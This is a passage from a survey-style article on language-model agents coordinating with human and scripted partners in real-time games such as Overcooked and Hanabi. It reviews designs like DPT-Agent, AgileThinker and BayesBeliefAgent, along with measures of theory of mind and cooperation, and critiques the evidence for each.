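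One such rule tells the machine to prepare beef if fewer than three pieces are cooking or ready. The model may have written the rule several seconds earlier, but the machine checks the condition against the current state of the kitchen, which helps with stale information.

In one game, the partner was a program that only prepared beef. By timestep 78, about 20 seconds in, the model had detected this and recommended that the agent handle the lettuce, bread and assembly. Advice based on an unfamiliar partner's habits stays useful much longer than advice about a single item, such as one onion.

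#### Results with rule-based partners

The test game has burgers instead of soups. A correct burger earns 15 to 25 points, while a missed order or a wrong delivery deducts 10. Beef left too long in the pan catches fire. Each timestep lasts 0.25 seconds.

The researchers paired 17 language models with three programs, one that handled beef, one that handled lettuce, and one that assembled and served. They compared DPT-Agent with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a short thought and then chooses an action. In this test, the ReAct agents had no machine acting for them in the background.

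| Model | Seconds per answer in DPT-Agent | ReAct | DPT-Agent without partner inference | DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 36.0 | −43.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-671b | 34.6 | 20.7 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 35.7 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 | −6.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70b | 2.9 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 28.1 |
| Average of 17 models | 10.1 | 11.8 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

The difference was clearest with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Under ReAct, it took 39 seconds per answer, or 156 timesteps, and contributed nothing to any burger the team delivered. In DPT-Agent, it was almost as slow, but the agent's state machine kept cooking while the model produced its answer, and the team's score rose by 98 points. GPT-4o, which answers in a few seconds, gained very little.

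Inferring the partner's habits made a much smaller difference. It raised the average by 2.4 points and helped with only 10 of the 17 models. With o3-mini-high, the agent did better without it.

#### Results with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 students and kept data from 68. Each student played two games of just over two minutes with each of four agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. This time the ReAct and Reflexion agents also had a finite-state machine. Reflexion is a design in which the model criticizes its own mistakes. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

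| Map | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without partner inference | DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Counter Circuit (36 people) | 99.0 (9.9) | 97.8 (7.2) | 103.2 (7.1) | 111.5 (5.4) |
| New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) | 115.0 (9.3) | 119.7 (10.5) | 152.0 (8.1) | 160.6 (8.0) |

DPT-Agent's lead over ReAct is convincing on the second map, where it equals the points for about two burgers. On the first map, its lead of 12.5 points is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two scores.

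Removing partner inference lowered the score by about eight points on each map, less than the value of one burger. The difference is within the reported errors, although Zhang and colleagues call it a significant improvement. People ranked the full agent highest for cooperation on the first map but preferred the version without partner inference on the second, perhaps because that version did slightly more of the work.

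#### How much the machine contributes

The finite-state machine may account for most of DPT-Agent's performance. In a single-player version of Counter Circuit, the machine scored 65 without a language model, and no language-model agent scored higher. DPT-Agent without partner inference scored 60 with its best model and only 21 with GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the human study. In that kitchen, at least, the language model's instructions lowered the machine's score.

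The human study had no machine-only agent, so it cannot show whether the same happens with people. DPT-Agent may have beaten the other designs partly by interfering less. Its published prompt tells the model to assign no tasks when the machine can manage alone, whereas the ReAct prompt asks for enough tasks to keep the agent busy. A machine-only agent would be an easy and important comparison. However, a fixed program cannot detect that its partner only prepares beef, so a language model should be more useful when partners are more unusual than most students.

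Neither of these human studies included an agent trained with a partner population, such as GAMMA, so they do not show whether language-model agents are better partners than conventionally trained agents. Both studies also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. A newer model would probably draw better conclusions about a partner, but it might not reach them sooner, since GPT-6.1-sol takes 19 seconds per answer.

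### AgileThinker: using unfinished reasoning

DPT-Agent's machine cannot use the model's reasoning until the model has finished. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AgileThinker, which runs two language models in parallel. A planning model reasons at length about a situation that may already be several timesteps old. Towards the end of each timestep, a faster model reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. For example, if the planner has worked out that the second pot will soon be free, the faster model can use that even if the rest of the plan is incomplete or out of date.

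The team tested this in Overcooked with a scripted partner who chose at random between taking onions to a pot and leaving them on a counter. They measured time in tokens. The game moved forward one timestep each time the model produced a set number of tokens, even if it had not chosen an action, so fewer tokens per timestep meant more time pressure. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per timestep | Fast model only | Planning model only | AgileThinker |
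|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The planner was excellent when it had enough time and nearly useless when it didn't. AgileThinker lost much less.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in writing plans as code, as DPT-Agent does. A reasoning model that wrote complete programs for the cook scored only 0.37 at 8,000 tokens per timestep. One program left the cook standing with an onion when every pot was full, because it had no rule for putting the onion down and fetching a plate. Successive programs had different priorities, so the cook switched back and forth between jobs. DPT-Agent is less prone to this because its model adds rules to a working machine instead of replacing it.

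These tests run far more slowly than a game with a person. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, and AgileThinker scored 0.89 in Overcooked, but each timestep lasted six minutes, 1,440 times as long as the 0.25-second timestep in the DPT-Agent study. At their measured speed of about 0.047 seconds per token, a model could generate only five tokens in 0.25 seconds. The result supports sharing unfinished reasoning, but it does not show that these models could play Overcooked with a person at normal speed.

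### Training a model under a clock

All these designs add something fast to a model that learned to reason while the world waited. In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues instead trained the model itself to decide when to keep thinking and when to act. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and changed its training in three ways:

1. **Practise with the clock running.** If the model has not chosen an action when the timestep ends, the game moves on without one.
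2. **Show new states during reasoning.** Normally the model sees a new state only after it has acted. Here, each new state appears in the middle of its reasoning, so it can abandon a plan that no longer works.
3. **Speed up gradually.** Training starts at 1,600 tokens per timestep and shortens the timestep every 40 training steps. To reach 50 tokens over 640 training steps, each reduction has to be about 20%.

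The second change addresses the stale-state problem directly. In the onion example, the model would see its partner pick up the onion after 0.75 seconds and could switch to fetching a dish.

Schneider and colleagues tested the method in Snake and in Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. When they cut the time limit from 400 to 50 tokens per timestep, a model trained without a clock lost at least 97% of its reward. The new method lost 18% on the tasks it had trained on and 31% on new ones. AgileThinker, built on the model trained without a clock, lost 60% on the trained tasks.

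The table shows what each change contributed in Snake. Each row adds one change to the row above. Scores are for trained tasks, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | 200 tokens per timestep | 50 tokens per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Clock running | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| New states shown during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Clock speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 |

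Seeing new states helped a great deal at 200 tokens per timestep but little at 50, when the model had hardly any time to use them. At 50 tokens, the gradual increase in pressure mattered more.

A simpler solution is to give the model a strict limit and force it to act at every timestep. This removes delays but causes more bad decisions. In an unfamiliar Frogger task at 50 tokens per timestep, the limited model lost no games through delay but lost 76% through reasoning mistakes. The model trained without a clock lost every game by failing to act in time. The new method lost 19% of games through delay and 12% through mistakes, and won the other 69%.

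An agent trained this way could be fast enough for a shared kitchen. Generating 50 tokens per 0.25-second timestep requires 200 tokens per second, which is plausible for a small model on good hardware. But both games are single-player, so the experiment does not test whether the method works with a partner. Training also requires controlling the game's speed. A designer can slow down a simulated partner, but people who slow down to a fraction of their normal speed would probably behave differently.

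### Moving the slow thinking between games

A strong model that is too slow to help during a game can still help between games. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev, the faster model. The teacher analyzed Jev's failures, tested other actions in paused copies of the game, and wrote short instructions. One instruction for Mario, for example, was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then tried the instructions in real time, and the researchers kept them only if they raised its score on separate tasks.

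After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and it improved in all six games. Jev never had to wait for the teacher during play. The improvement depended on practice. In a one-round comparison, Jev scored 13.08 with instructions based only on reading about its failures and 19.35 with instructions that both models had tested.

The same approach could suit someone who works with an agent every day. After each session, a slow model could describe the person's habits and write advice for the next session, much as CooT learns from its record of earlier games. Testing that advice would be harder than in Mario, where the teacher can restart from a saved moment and try a different jump. Because it can't do this with a person, the teacher would have to practise with a simulated version of them, and the quality of its advice would depend on how closely the simulation matched the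 person.

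## Why reading the partner correctly may not change what the agent does

A language model that answers in time can still be a poor partner, because it may recognize what its partner is doing and choose an action that doesn't fit with it. Suppose the agent is going to fetch a dish when the person picks one up. The agent correctly infers that the person is about to plate the soup, but it fetches a second dish anyway because it has already started.

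### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, divide it into two abilities. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict what another player will do. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to respond well to that player, which they measure by the reward an agent misses:

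Δ = Σ (rₜ* − rₜ), summed over all rounds,

where rₜ* is the reward in round t from the best response to this partner and rₜ is the reward the agent actually earned. They call Δ *regret*, though here it counts lost reward, not prediction errors as in the TALENTS guarantee.

When testing people, it is usually enough to check whether they can predict an opponent's move, since someone who expects "rock" will play "paper". Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume language models will act on their predictions in this way. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that always made the same move. Players gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss, so a player choosing at random would average 1 point per round less than one who always won.

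| Player | Correct predictions | Points missed per round if it had acted on its predictions | Points actually missed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. This may be because the prediction and the move came from separate prompts. But Mixtral still missed out on 0.64 points per round when its prediction was included in the prompt for its move. Even when told the opponent's next move, Llama 3 70B missed out on 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the simple program, which had to learn the scoring by trial and error.

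The DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting its opponent poorly. It was less reliable against opponents that reacted to its moves, missing 0.91 points per round against one of them. All these models are now old, and the failure against a fixed opponent may have disappeared. The more lasting result is that a model can predict well without playing well, or the reverse, so a test of one ability is weak evidence about the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this mismatch the *knowing-doing gap*.

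### Evidence from newer models

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, in a simulated house. Most teams had two or three AI agents, each with different information, access to only some rooms and a small number of messages. After each task, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. In the harder set of tasks, the models answered 45% of these questions correctly on average but completed only 3% to 8% of the tasks. No model completed any hard task on all three of its attempts. In one failure, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know.

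The hard tasks probably exaggerate the gap, because the program that generated them worked mostly from examples that current models had failed. Those models included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, two of the seven tested. In the standard set, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The teams also consisted entirely of programs.

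Models that fail to use what they know about a partner may not improve when made to think about the partner before every decision. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 household tasks, with the same language model controlling both a robot and a simulated human. It compared four models, each with four different amounts of shared information. Requiring the models to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The models mentioned their partner much more often, but this did not help them finish tasks.

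Showing an agent what its partner was doing when they were in the same room worked better. With DeepSeek V3.2, it reduced unnecessary rearranging from 38% of actions to 28%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the predictions made agents commit too early. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to carry the plates will leave them where they are. The predictions also used up some of the 250 tokens allowed per decision, which may have contributed. Either way, part of the problem was that the predictions were wrong, whereas the agent with two dishes had read its partner correctly.

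### BayesBeliefAgent: deciding when to drop a plan

An agent that chooses skills instead of single moves can be slow to act on what it learns about its partner. ProAgent, for example, normally asks its language model for a new skill only when the current one finishes or fails, so a new belief about the partner has no effect until then. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* introduces a measure of this problem, the *belief-action gap*. It takes the decisions at which the agent has correctly identified its partner's current skill and measures the share at which the agent still chooses or continues a skill that does not fit.

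The same paper presents BayesBeliefAgent, which can interrupt itself. The agent plays the burrito-making game and considers six possible jobs for its partner, such as preparing rice or washing plates. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule over at most the last ten timesteps. Its starting belief depends on which jobs the partner seems to have completed so far:

b(ψ) = (C(ψ) + 1) / Σ (C(ψ′) + 1), with the sum over all six jobs,

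where C(ψ) is the number of times the partner has completed job ψ. If the partner has prepared rice four times and done nothing else, the agent gives "rice" a starting probability of 5/10 and each other job 1/10.

The agent measures how well a partner's move fits a job by how likely its own controller would be to make that move while doing the job. This requires no data about the partner, but a person who takes an unusual route to the rice could appear to have changed jobs.

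At every timestep, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the job that seemed most likely *before* the partner's latest move.
2. It calculates how probable the partner's recent behaviour would be if the partner were still doing that job. A probability below 0.04 counts as a contradiction.
3. It decides whether the contradiction justifies an interruption.
4. It updates its belief with the new move.
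5. If it has decided to interrupt, it drops its current skill and asks the language model for another, supplying the updated belief.

#### Why the test comes before the update

Suppose the agent gives "rice" a probability of 0.70 and "washing plates" 0.30. The partner then makes a move that has probability 0.02 under "rice" and 0.60 under "washing plates". If the agent tests the move against "rice", the more likely option before the move, the probability of 0.02 is below the 0.04 threshold, so the agent detects a change.

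If the agent updated its belief before checking the partner's move for a contradiction, the probability of "washing plates" would rise to about 0.93. The agent would then test the move against "washing plates" and find no contradiction. The better the update worked, the harder it would be to detect that the move had been a surprise. The agent would hold the right belief but continue with a plan based on the earlier, wrong one.

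A contradiction leads to an interruption only under four conditions:

- **Stable estimate:** the same job has been the most likely one for three updates in a row.
- **Confidence:** that job has a probability of at least 0.65.
- **Mid-skill:** the agent is in the middle of a skill. Otherwise it would ask for a new one anyway.
- **Cooldown:** at least six timesteps have passed since the last interruption.

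The first two conditions matter because a surprising move is informative only if the agent had a firm expectation. An agent that considered rice and plates equally likely has not yet built its plan around either.

As written, a long run of ordinary moves can trigger the contradiction test, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of several recent moves and compares the product with a fixed threshold. If each move has a probability of 0.6, the product is 0.36 after two moves but 0.028 after seven. Such false triggers were probably rare in the experiments, because the agent seldom interrupted itself.

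#### What interruption changed

The researchers used GPT-4o as the planner and tested the agent with 12 programs with built-in preferences, in three groups of four. The table shows averages over the groups.

| Measure | Open: ProAgent | Open: BayesBeliefAgent | Ring: ProAgent | Ring: BayesBeliefAgent | Forced Coordination: ProAgent | Forced Coordination: BayesBeliefAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
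| Partner's skill identified correctly | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Suitable skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Both cooks using the same skill | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The two agents read their partners equally well, but in Open, BayesBeliefAgent's gap was half the size of ProAgent's. An appendix describes the "ProAgent" in this comparison as a version of BayesBeliefAgent that cannot interrupt itself. If so, the equal accuracy is unsurprising, and the comparison isolates the effect of interruption better than comparing two different designs would.

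An ablation separately tested the belief's two uses, triggering interruptions and describing the partner in the prompt. With the first partner group in Open, the full agent scored 1,533. It scored 1,405 with only the interruptions, 1,190 with only the description, and 1,080 without any belief. The agent therefore gained more from being forced to reconsider than from reading about its partner. Across seven settings, interruption reliably reduced the belief-action gap in five but reliably raised the score in only two.

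The gap also depends on how the researchers defined a suitable skill. They used a fixed table of which jobs go together, regardless of the current state of the kitchen. While the partner prepares rice, for instance, preparing meat counts as suitable but serving does not. An agent that delivers a finished burrito at that moment adds to the gap, even though the delivery earns points.

#### Fewer interruptions for the same score

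Perhaps any agent that reconsidered more often would do as well. The researchers tested three simpler triggers with the same planner and the same belief in the prompt. These are the results for the first partner group in Open:

| When the agent reconsiders | Score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| After a contradiction | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten timesteps | 1,490 | 43 |
| When another language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 |
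| When the partner completes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |

The scores are practically equal, so the advantage is fewer replans, which matters in real time. GPT-4o took about five seconds per answer in the DPT-Agent tests. At that speed, two replans would take about ten seconds and 169 would take about 14 minutes, while a game of 2,400 timesteps lasts four minutes at ten timesteps per second. But replanning selectively does not always score best. With the second partner group in Open, reconsidering every ten timesteps scored 515, compared with 337 for the contradiction test.

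#### Limits of the approach

Interrupting a bad plan does not help if the planner cannot find a good one to replace it. In Forced Coordination, BayesBeliefAgent scored between 9 and 18, less than the value of one delivery. In Ring, it averaged 663 with the first partner group, but with a standard deviation of 468.

At least one of the trained agents, GAMMA and TALENTS, outscored the GPT-4o agent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 did not change this, as it raised the score in three of the six Open and Ring settings and lowered it in the other three.

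All the partners were programs. They moved between jobs during a game, but their underlying preferences didn't change. People hesitate, make mistakes and react to the agent, and any of these could create a false contradiction or hide a real one.

### When partners reason to mismatched depths

A sensible response to a partner can also fail because the partner is responding at the same time. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using levels of reasoning like those in NestRL, where each agent above level 0 assumes that its partner is one level below it.

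In their simplest game, two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points if they choose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- **Level 0** sees that its partner chose A and switches to B.
- **Level 1** expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- **Level 2** expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

A pair succeeds only if one agent stays and the other switches, which happens when their levels of reasoning differ by exactly one. Over 15 rounds in which agents saw only the previous choice, these pairs earned all 75 points and every other pair earned none. Two level-1 agents fail because each waits for the other to move. More reasoning does not help here, since a level-2 agent behaves just like a level-0 agent and the two fail when paired.

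The pattern was similar in a small, symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. Matched pairs took 44 to 51 timesteps on average to finish the task, and mismatched pairs took 84 to 100, with a time limit of 100.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. At each step it predicts what a partner at each level would do, counts the wrong predictions, and goes by the level with the fewest. It earned at least 70 of the 75 points with every fixed partner. But two copies of this agent earned nothing together, presumably because they kept revising their estimates in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the levels at random, favouring those with fewer errors, avoided this deadlock and earned 68 points with its own copy.

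Matching levels matters less when more combinations work. With three options instead of two and more random choices, some mismatched pairs earned over 60 points, and some matched pairs did worse than before. All the reasoning agents used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the partners in a further test were also programs. People may not keep to one level, so the experiment shows how two reasonable partners can block each other, but not how often this happens when one of them is a person.

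### Hints with an unstated meaning

An agent can also record a partner's action accurately but miss what the partner meant by it. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) studied this in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Hanabi is turn-based, so slow responses do not explain the failures.

Suppose the hints and visible cards leave four equally likely possibilities for one of your cards, and only one is safe to play. If you take the hints literally, the card has a 75% chance of failing. But if your partner hinted at only that card, and you both understand such a hint to mean "play this", the card is probably safe. The researchers calculated the literal chance of failure for every card played and subtracted the actual failure rate. They call the difference the *convention gap*.

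Pairs of people played cards with an average literal risk of 31%, but only 5% of them failed, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap was close to zero in games between rule-based programs, mostly because they played cards that were literally certain to be safe.

The researchers also analysed 2,035 games in which people played with one of three AI agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without aiming for a particular action. People took literal risks at similar rates with all three, between 38% and 41%. Their cards failed 14% of the time with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. Outer still differed from the other two when the researchers compared games by the same person.

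The agents also differed in how they read people's hints. Outer and Intentional took them almost entirely literally. Only six of their more than 7,600 plays carried any literal risk. Full treated a hint as a signal to play or discard. Its plays carried an average literal risk of 32%, and 15% of them failed.

People may misread agents too. Cards that people played without a hint pointing to them failed 22% of the time with a human partner, far below their literal risk of 69%. With an AI partner, such cards failed 84% of the time, above their literal risk of 72%. Perhaps people read a meaning into the agent's choices that was not there.

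Fukushima and colleagues warn that the gap does not prove that two players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce one. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players may rely on them less. Two people also supplied more than half of the human plays with AI partners.

In a shared kitchen, a person who sets a plate beside the pot may mean "you serve this one". BayesBeliefAgent reduces the weight it gives to putting down and passing items to 0.35 because these actions fit several jobs. The lower weight is reasonable for working out the partner's job, but it discounts the actions a person would most likely use as a signal.

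### Predicting what people report thinking

In most of these experiments, researchers could check an agent's reading of its partner because the partner was a program. With people, the closest available check is to ask them. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 people working in pairs. The guide had a map with a route and described the route in a text chat. The follower had a map without the route and drew it in. Afterwards, both went through their own actions and chose labels for what they had been thinking, which produced 2,987 labelled actions.

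The researchers then gave language models a session's history, including the person's earlier labels, and asked them to predict the person's next labels. The table shows the range of accuracy for four general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and for Qwen3-4B, a small model given extra training on this dataset. The second column shows how often people chose the most common label in the test sessions.

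| What the person reported | Most common label | General models, followers | General models, guides | Trained small model, followers | Trained small model, guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the shared goal was | 57% | 64–75% | 35–56% | 81–88% | 37–51% |
| Whether the partner understood | 65% | 67–76% | 34–58% | 84% | 40–47% |
| Their own reason for acting | 42% | 52–60% | 23–32% | 65–70% | 28–30% |

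The models predicted followers' labels fairly well but guides' labels poorly. Always choosing the most common label would probably have worked better for guides, although the published label counts do not separate the two roles. A follower mostly reacts to instructions that appear in the chat, while a guide plans the route and monitors the follower without writing much of this down. Extra training improved predictions a lot for followers but hardly at all for guides, which suggests that the chat doesn't contain enough information about what the guide is thinking.

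The labels are imperfect because people may misremember their reasons or invent them afterwards, although brief voice reports during the task served as reminders. The participants had no time limit and could write to each other, so their thoughts were probably easier to follow than those of someone playing Overcooked.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models the person's own labels of their thinking and asked the models to predict the person's next action. The labels improved GPT-5.5's predictions only slightly. Its accuracy in predicting the type of action a follower would take rose from 56% to 58% when the guide could see the drawing, and from 59% to 61% when the guide could not.

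## What team scores hide about cooperation with people

Nearly every comparison of agents in Overcooked relies on the team's score. The score measures how many soups the team delivers, but not who made them or whether either cook used the other's help. Suppose two teams each deliver five soups in Counter Circuit, earning 100 points. In the first team, the person passes onions over the central counter and the agent puts them in the pot. In the second, the agent ignores the onions the person passes until the person gives up, and each cook then makes soup alone.

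### When cooperation is optional

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied this problem in two kinds of task. Cooperation is *required* in tasks like Forced Coordination, where the team cannot reach its goal unless both players take part, and *optional* in tasks like Counter Circuit, where one player could do the whole job alone.

When cooperation is optional, an agent trained only to maximize the score may never learn it. Passing onions across the counter raises the score only if one partner puts them there and the other picks them up. Cooking alone earns points from the start, so agents often settle on that before they have tried passing onions.

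To measure cooperation directly, the researchers describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can do it, and its effects. Two actions by different players form an *interdependence* if the first creates a condition that the second needs:

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ).

Here add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that the giver's action makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that the receiver's later action requires. The interdependence is *constructive* if it also meets two conditions:

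- **It reaches the goal.** The object ends up in something the team delivers.
- **It does not loop.** The giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver had not already held it in that state.

For example, when a person puts an onion on the counter, "onion on the counter" becomes true and the agent can now pick it up. If the onion ends up in a delivered soup, the exchange counts as constructive. If the agent puts the onion back and the person takes it again, the exchange doesn't count. If the agent never touches the onion, it has failed to use the opportunity the person created.

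### How often agents used their partners' help

The study tested Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy, Hidden-Utility and COLE, four agents trained with partner populations. Their first partner was a script that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit for the agent to cook. COLE missed 89% of these chances, and the Maximum Entropy agent missed 76%. Their teams scored 36 and 43 points respectively, or about two soups each. The other two agents used none of the onions, and their teams delivered no soups.

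The problem showed up in the score here because the script never changed its plan. But a person who is being ignored can respond by carrying the onions to the pot. The researchers recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot. According to the extended version of the paper, participants played 16 one-minute rounds with different agents. The table shows average results per round.

| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive exchanges | Optional: openings not taken up | Required: score | Required: constructive exchanges | Required: openings not taken up |
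|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum Entropy | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The agents missed 70% to 98% of the openings that people gave them when cooperation was optional, and 37% to 41% when it was required.

The correlation between score and constructive exchanges was 0.81 in the required kitchen and 0.19 in the optional one. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures shared about 66% of their variation in the required kitchen and about 4% in the optional one.

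The first correlation is less informative than it looks, because every soup in Forced Coordination requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter. At 20 points per soup, the table's averages give almost exactly four exchanges per soup for every agent, so more soups mean more exchanges regardless of the agent. In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives between 0.4 and 0.9 exchanges per soup, so people and agents mostly cooked separately.

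Games between copies of the same agent show more clearly that pairs with equal scores can differ widely in how much they cooperate. In Counter Circuit, a pair of COLE agents and a pair of Hidden-Utility agents each scored 120, but the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive exchanges and the Hidden-Utility pair only 1.8.

### What the exchange count misses

A person may put an onion on the counter because they picked it up by mistake or need a free hand for a dish, not because they want the agent to use it. Even in Forced Coordination, where agents depend on what their partner passes them, more than a third of openings went unused, perhaps because the pots were full or time ran out. The difference between the two kitchens is therefore better evidence than the 70% to 98% range alone. The study also didn't test pairs of people, so we don't know how often a human partner would have used the same openings.

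The measure also misses cooperation that involves no exchange. Two cooks who each run one pot and step out of each other's way may be working together very well.

The participants had a more favourable view of the agents than the exchange count suggests. After each round in Counter Circuit, they rated how strongly they agreed that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. The average was 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above the midpoint (p = .003). Biswas and colleagues conclude that people can feel they are cooperating when their actions show little sign of it. But the participants may have been reacting to something the exchange count leaves out, such as an agent moving aside for them. The test also appears to treat the 169 ratings as independent, although each person gave several, so the significance is probably overstated.

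### Rewarding exchanges during training

If agents ignore their partners because the score gives them no reason to do otherwise, a designer could reward exchanges directly. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the methods with the reward

r = r_task + α · r_teaming,

where r_task is the ordinary reward, r_teaming measures constructive exchanges, and α was 0.3. Over 5 million timesteps, constructive exchanges increased steadily with all three methods, while they hardly changed under the ordinary reward. Task scores were about the same either way.

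The experiment suggests that agents can learn to exchange objects without getting worse at cooking. But the results come only from training curves, and the researchers did not test the new agents with people. The rule against loops stops an agent from earning the bonus by passing one onion back and forth, but the agent could still earn it by putting every onion on the counter for its partner, even when carrying them to the pot itself would be quicker.

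### People change while the score stays flat

A stable score can also hide changes in the person's behaviour. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had people play 20 rounds in Cramped Room with the same partner. After removing inactive participants, they had 23 people who played with a self-play agent and 18 pairs of people who played together.

The human pairs improved steadily. The scores of human-agent teams did not change significantly and stayed well below the 7.5 dishes per round that two copies of the agent delivered. But within these teams, people delivered a growing share of the soups and left more of the onion work to the agent. The agent's policy was fixed, so the change must have started with the people.

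McDonald and Gonzalez think people were still learning, but that their progress did not affect the score because the agent could do most of the job alone. People may instead have simply liked delivering soup, or found that the agent got in their way less when they did. The study mainly demonstrated new software for such experiments and did not test these explanations. It still shows that a flat average score is weak evidence that nobody adapted.

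### The partner people prefer

People can prefer one AI partner to another even when team scores are similar. In an early example, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a rule-based program called SmartBot and with an agent trained by other-play, without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question about teamwork, trust and how well they understood their partner, and they generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

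Hu and colleagues found that people scored much higher with other-play than with self-play, which made other-play look like a success. But their comparison could not show whether people would rather play with a simple program whose hints they understood.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a similar result from a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people. The score a person and an agent achieved together predicted the person's preference for that agent less well than some measures taken from games between AI agents, including how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other agents.

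#### Choosing the agent's role

In Overcooked, people also value being able to decide what their partner does. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an agent with adjustable preferences for three actions: putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it. Its reward at each timestep was

r′ = R + Σ ωₖ · nₖ, summed over the three actions,

where R is the ordinary reward, nₖ is 1 if the agent has just performed action k and 0 otherwise, and ωₖ is that action's weight. The weights changed randomly from game to game in training, and the agent could see them, so one network learned many ways of playing. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also uses random weights, but gives them to the training partners. Here, the person can set the weights of the agent itself to "encourage" (1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1).

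In the first experiment, 59 people compared a self-play agent with this adjustable agent, whose settings were hidden and neutral. They scored higher with the adjustable agent in four of the five kitchens, all but Forced Coordination, and preferred it in those same four.

The second experiment separated them. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with an agent they could adjust, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. They rated each partner on a 21-step scale and then chose one for a final round. The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings after accounting for the others. The first two rows are relative to the agent with hidden settings.

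| Feature | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Person chooses the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more soup delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the agent more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. Control raised enjoyment slightly more than delivering one extra soup did. Most people chose the adjustable agent for the final round.

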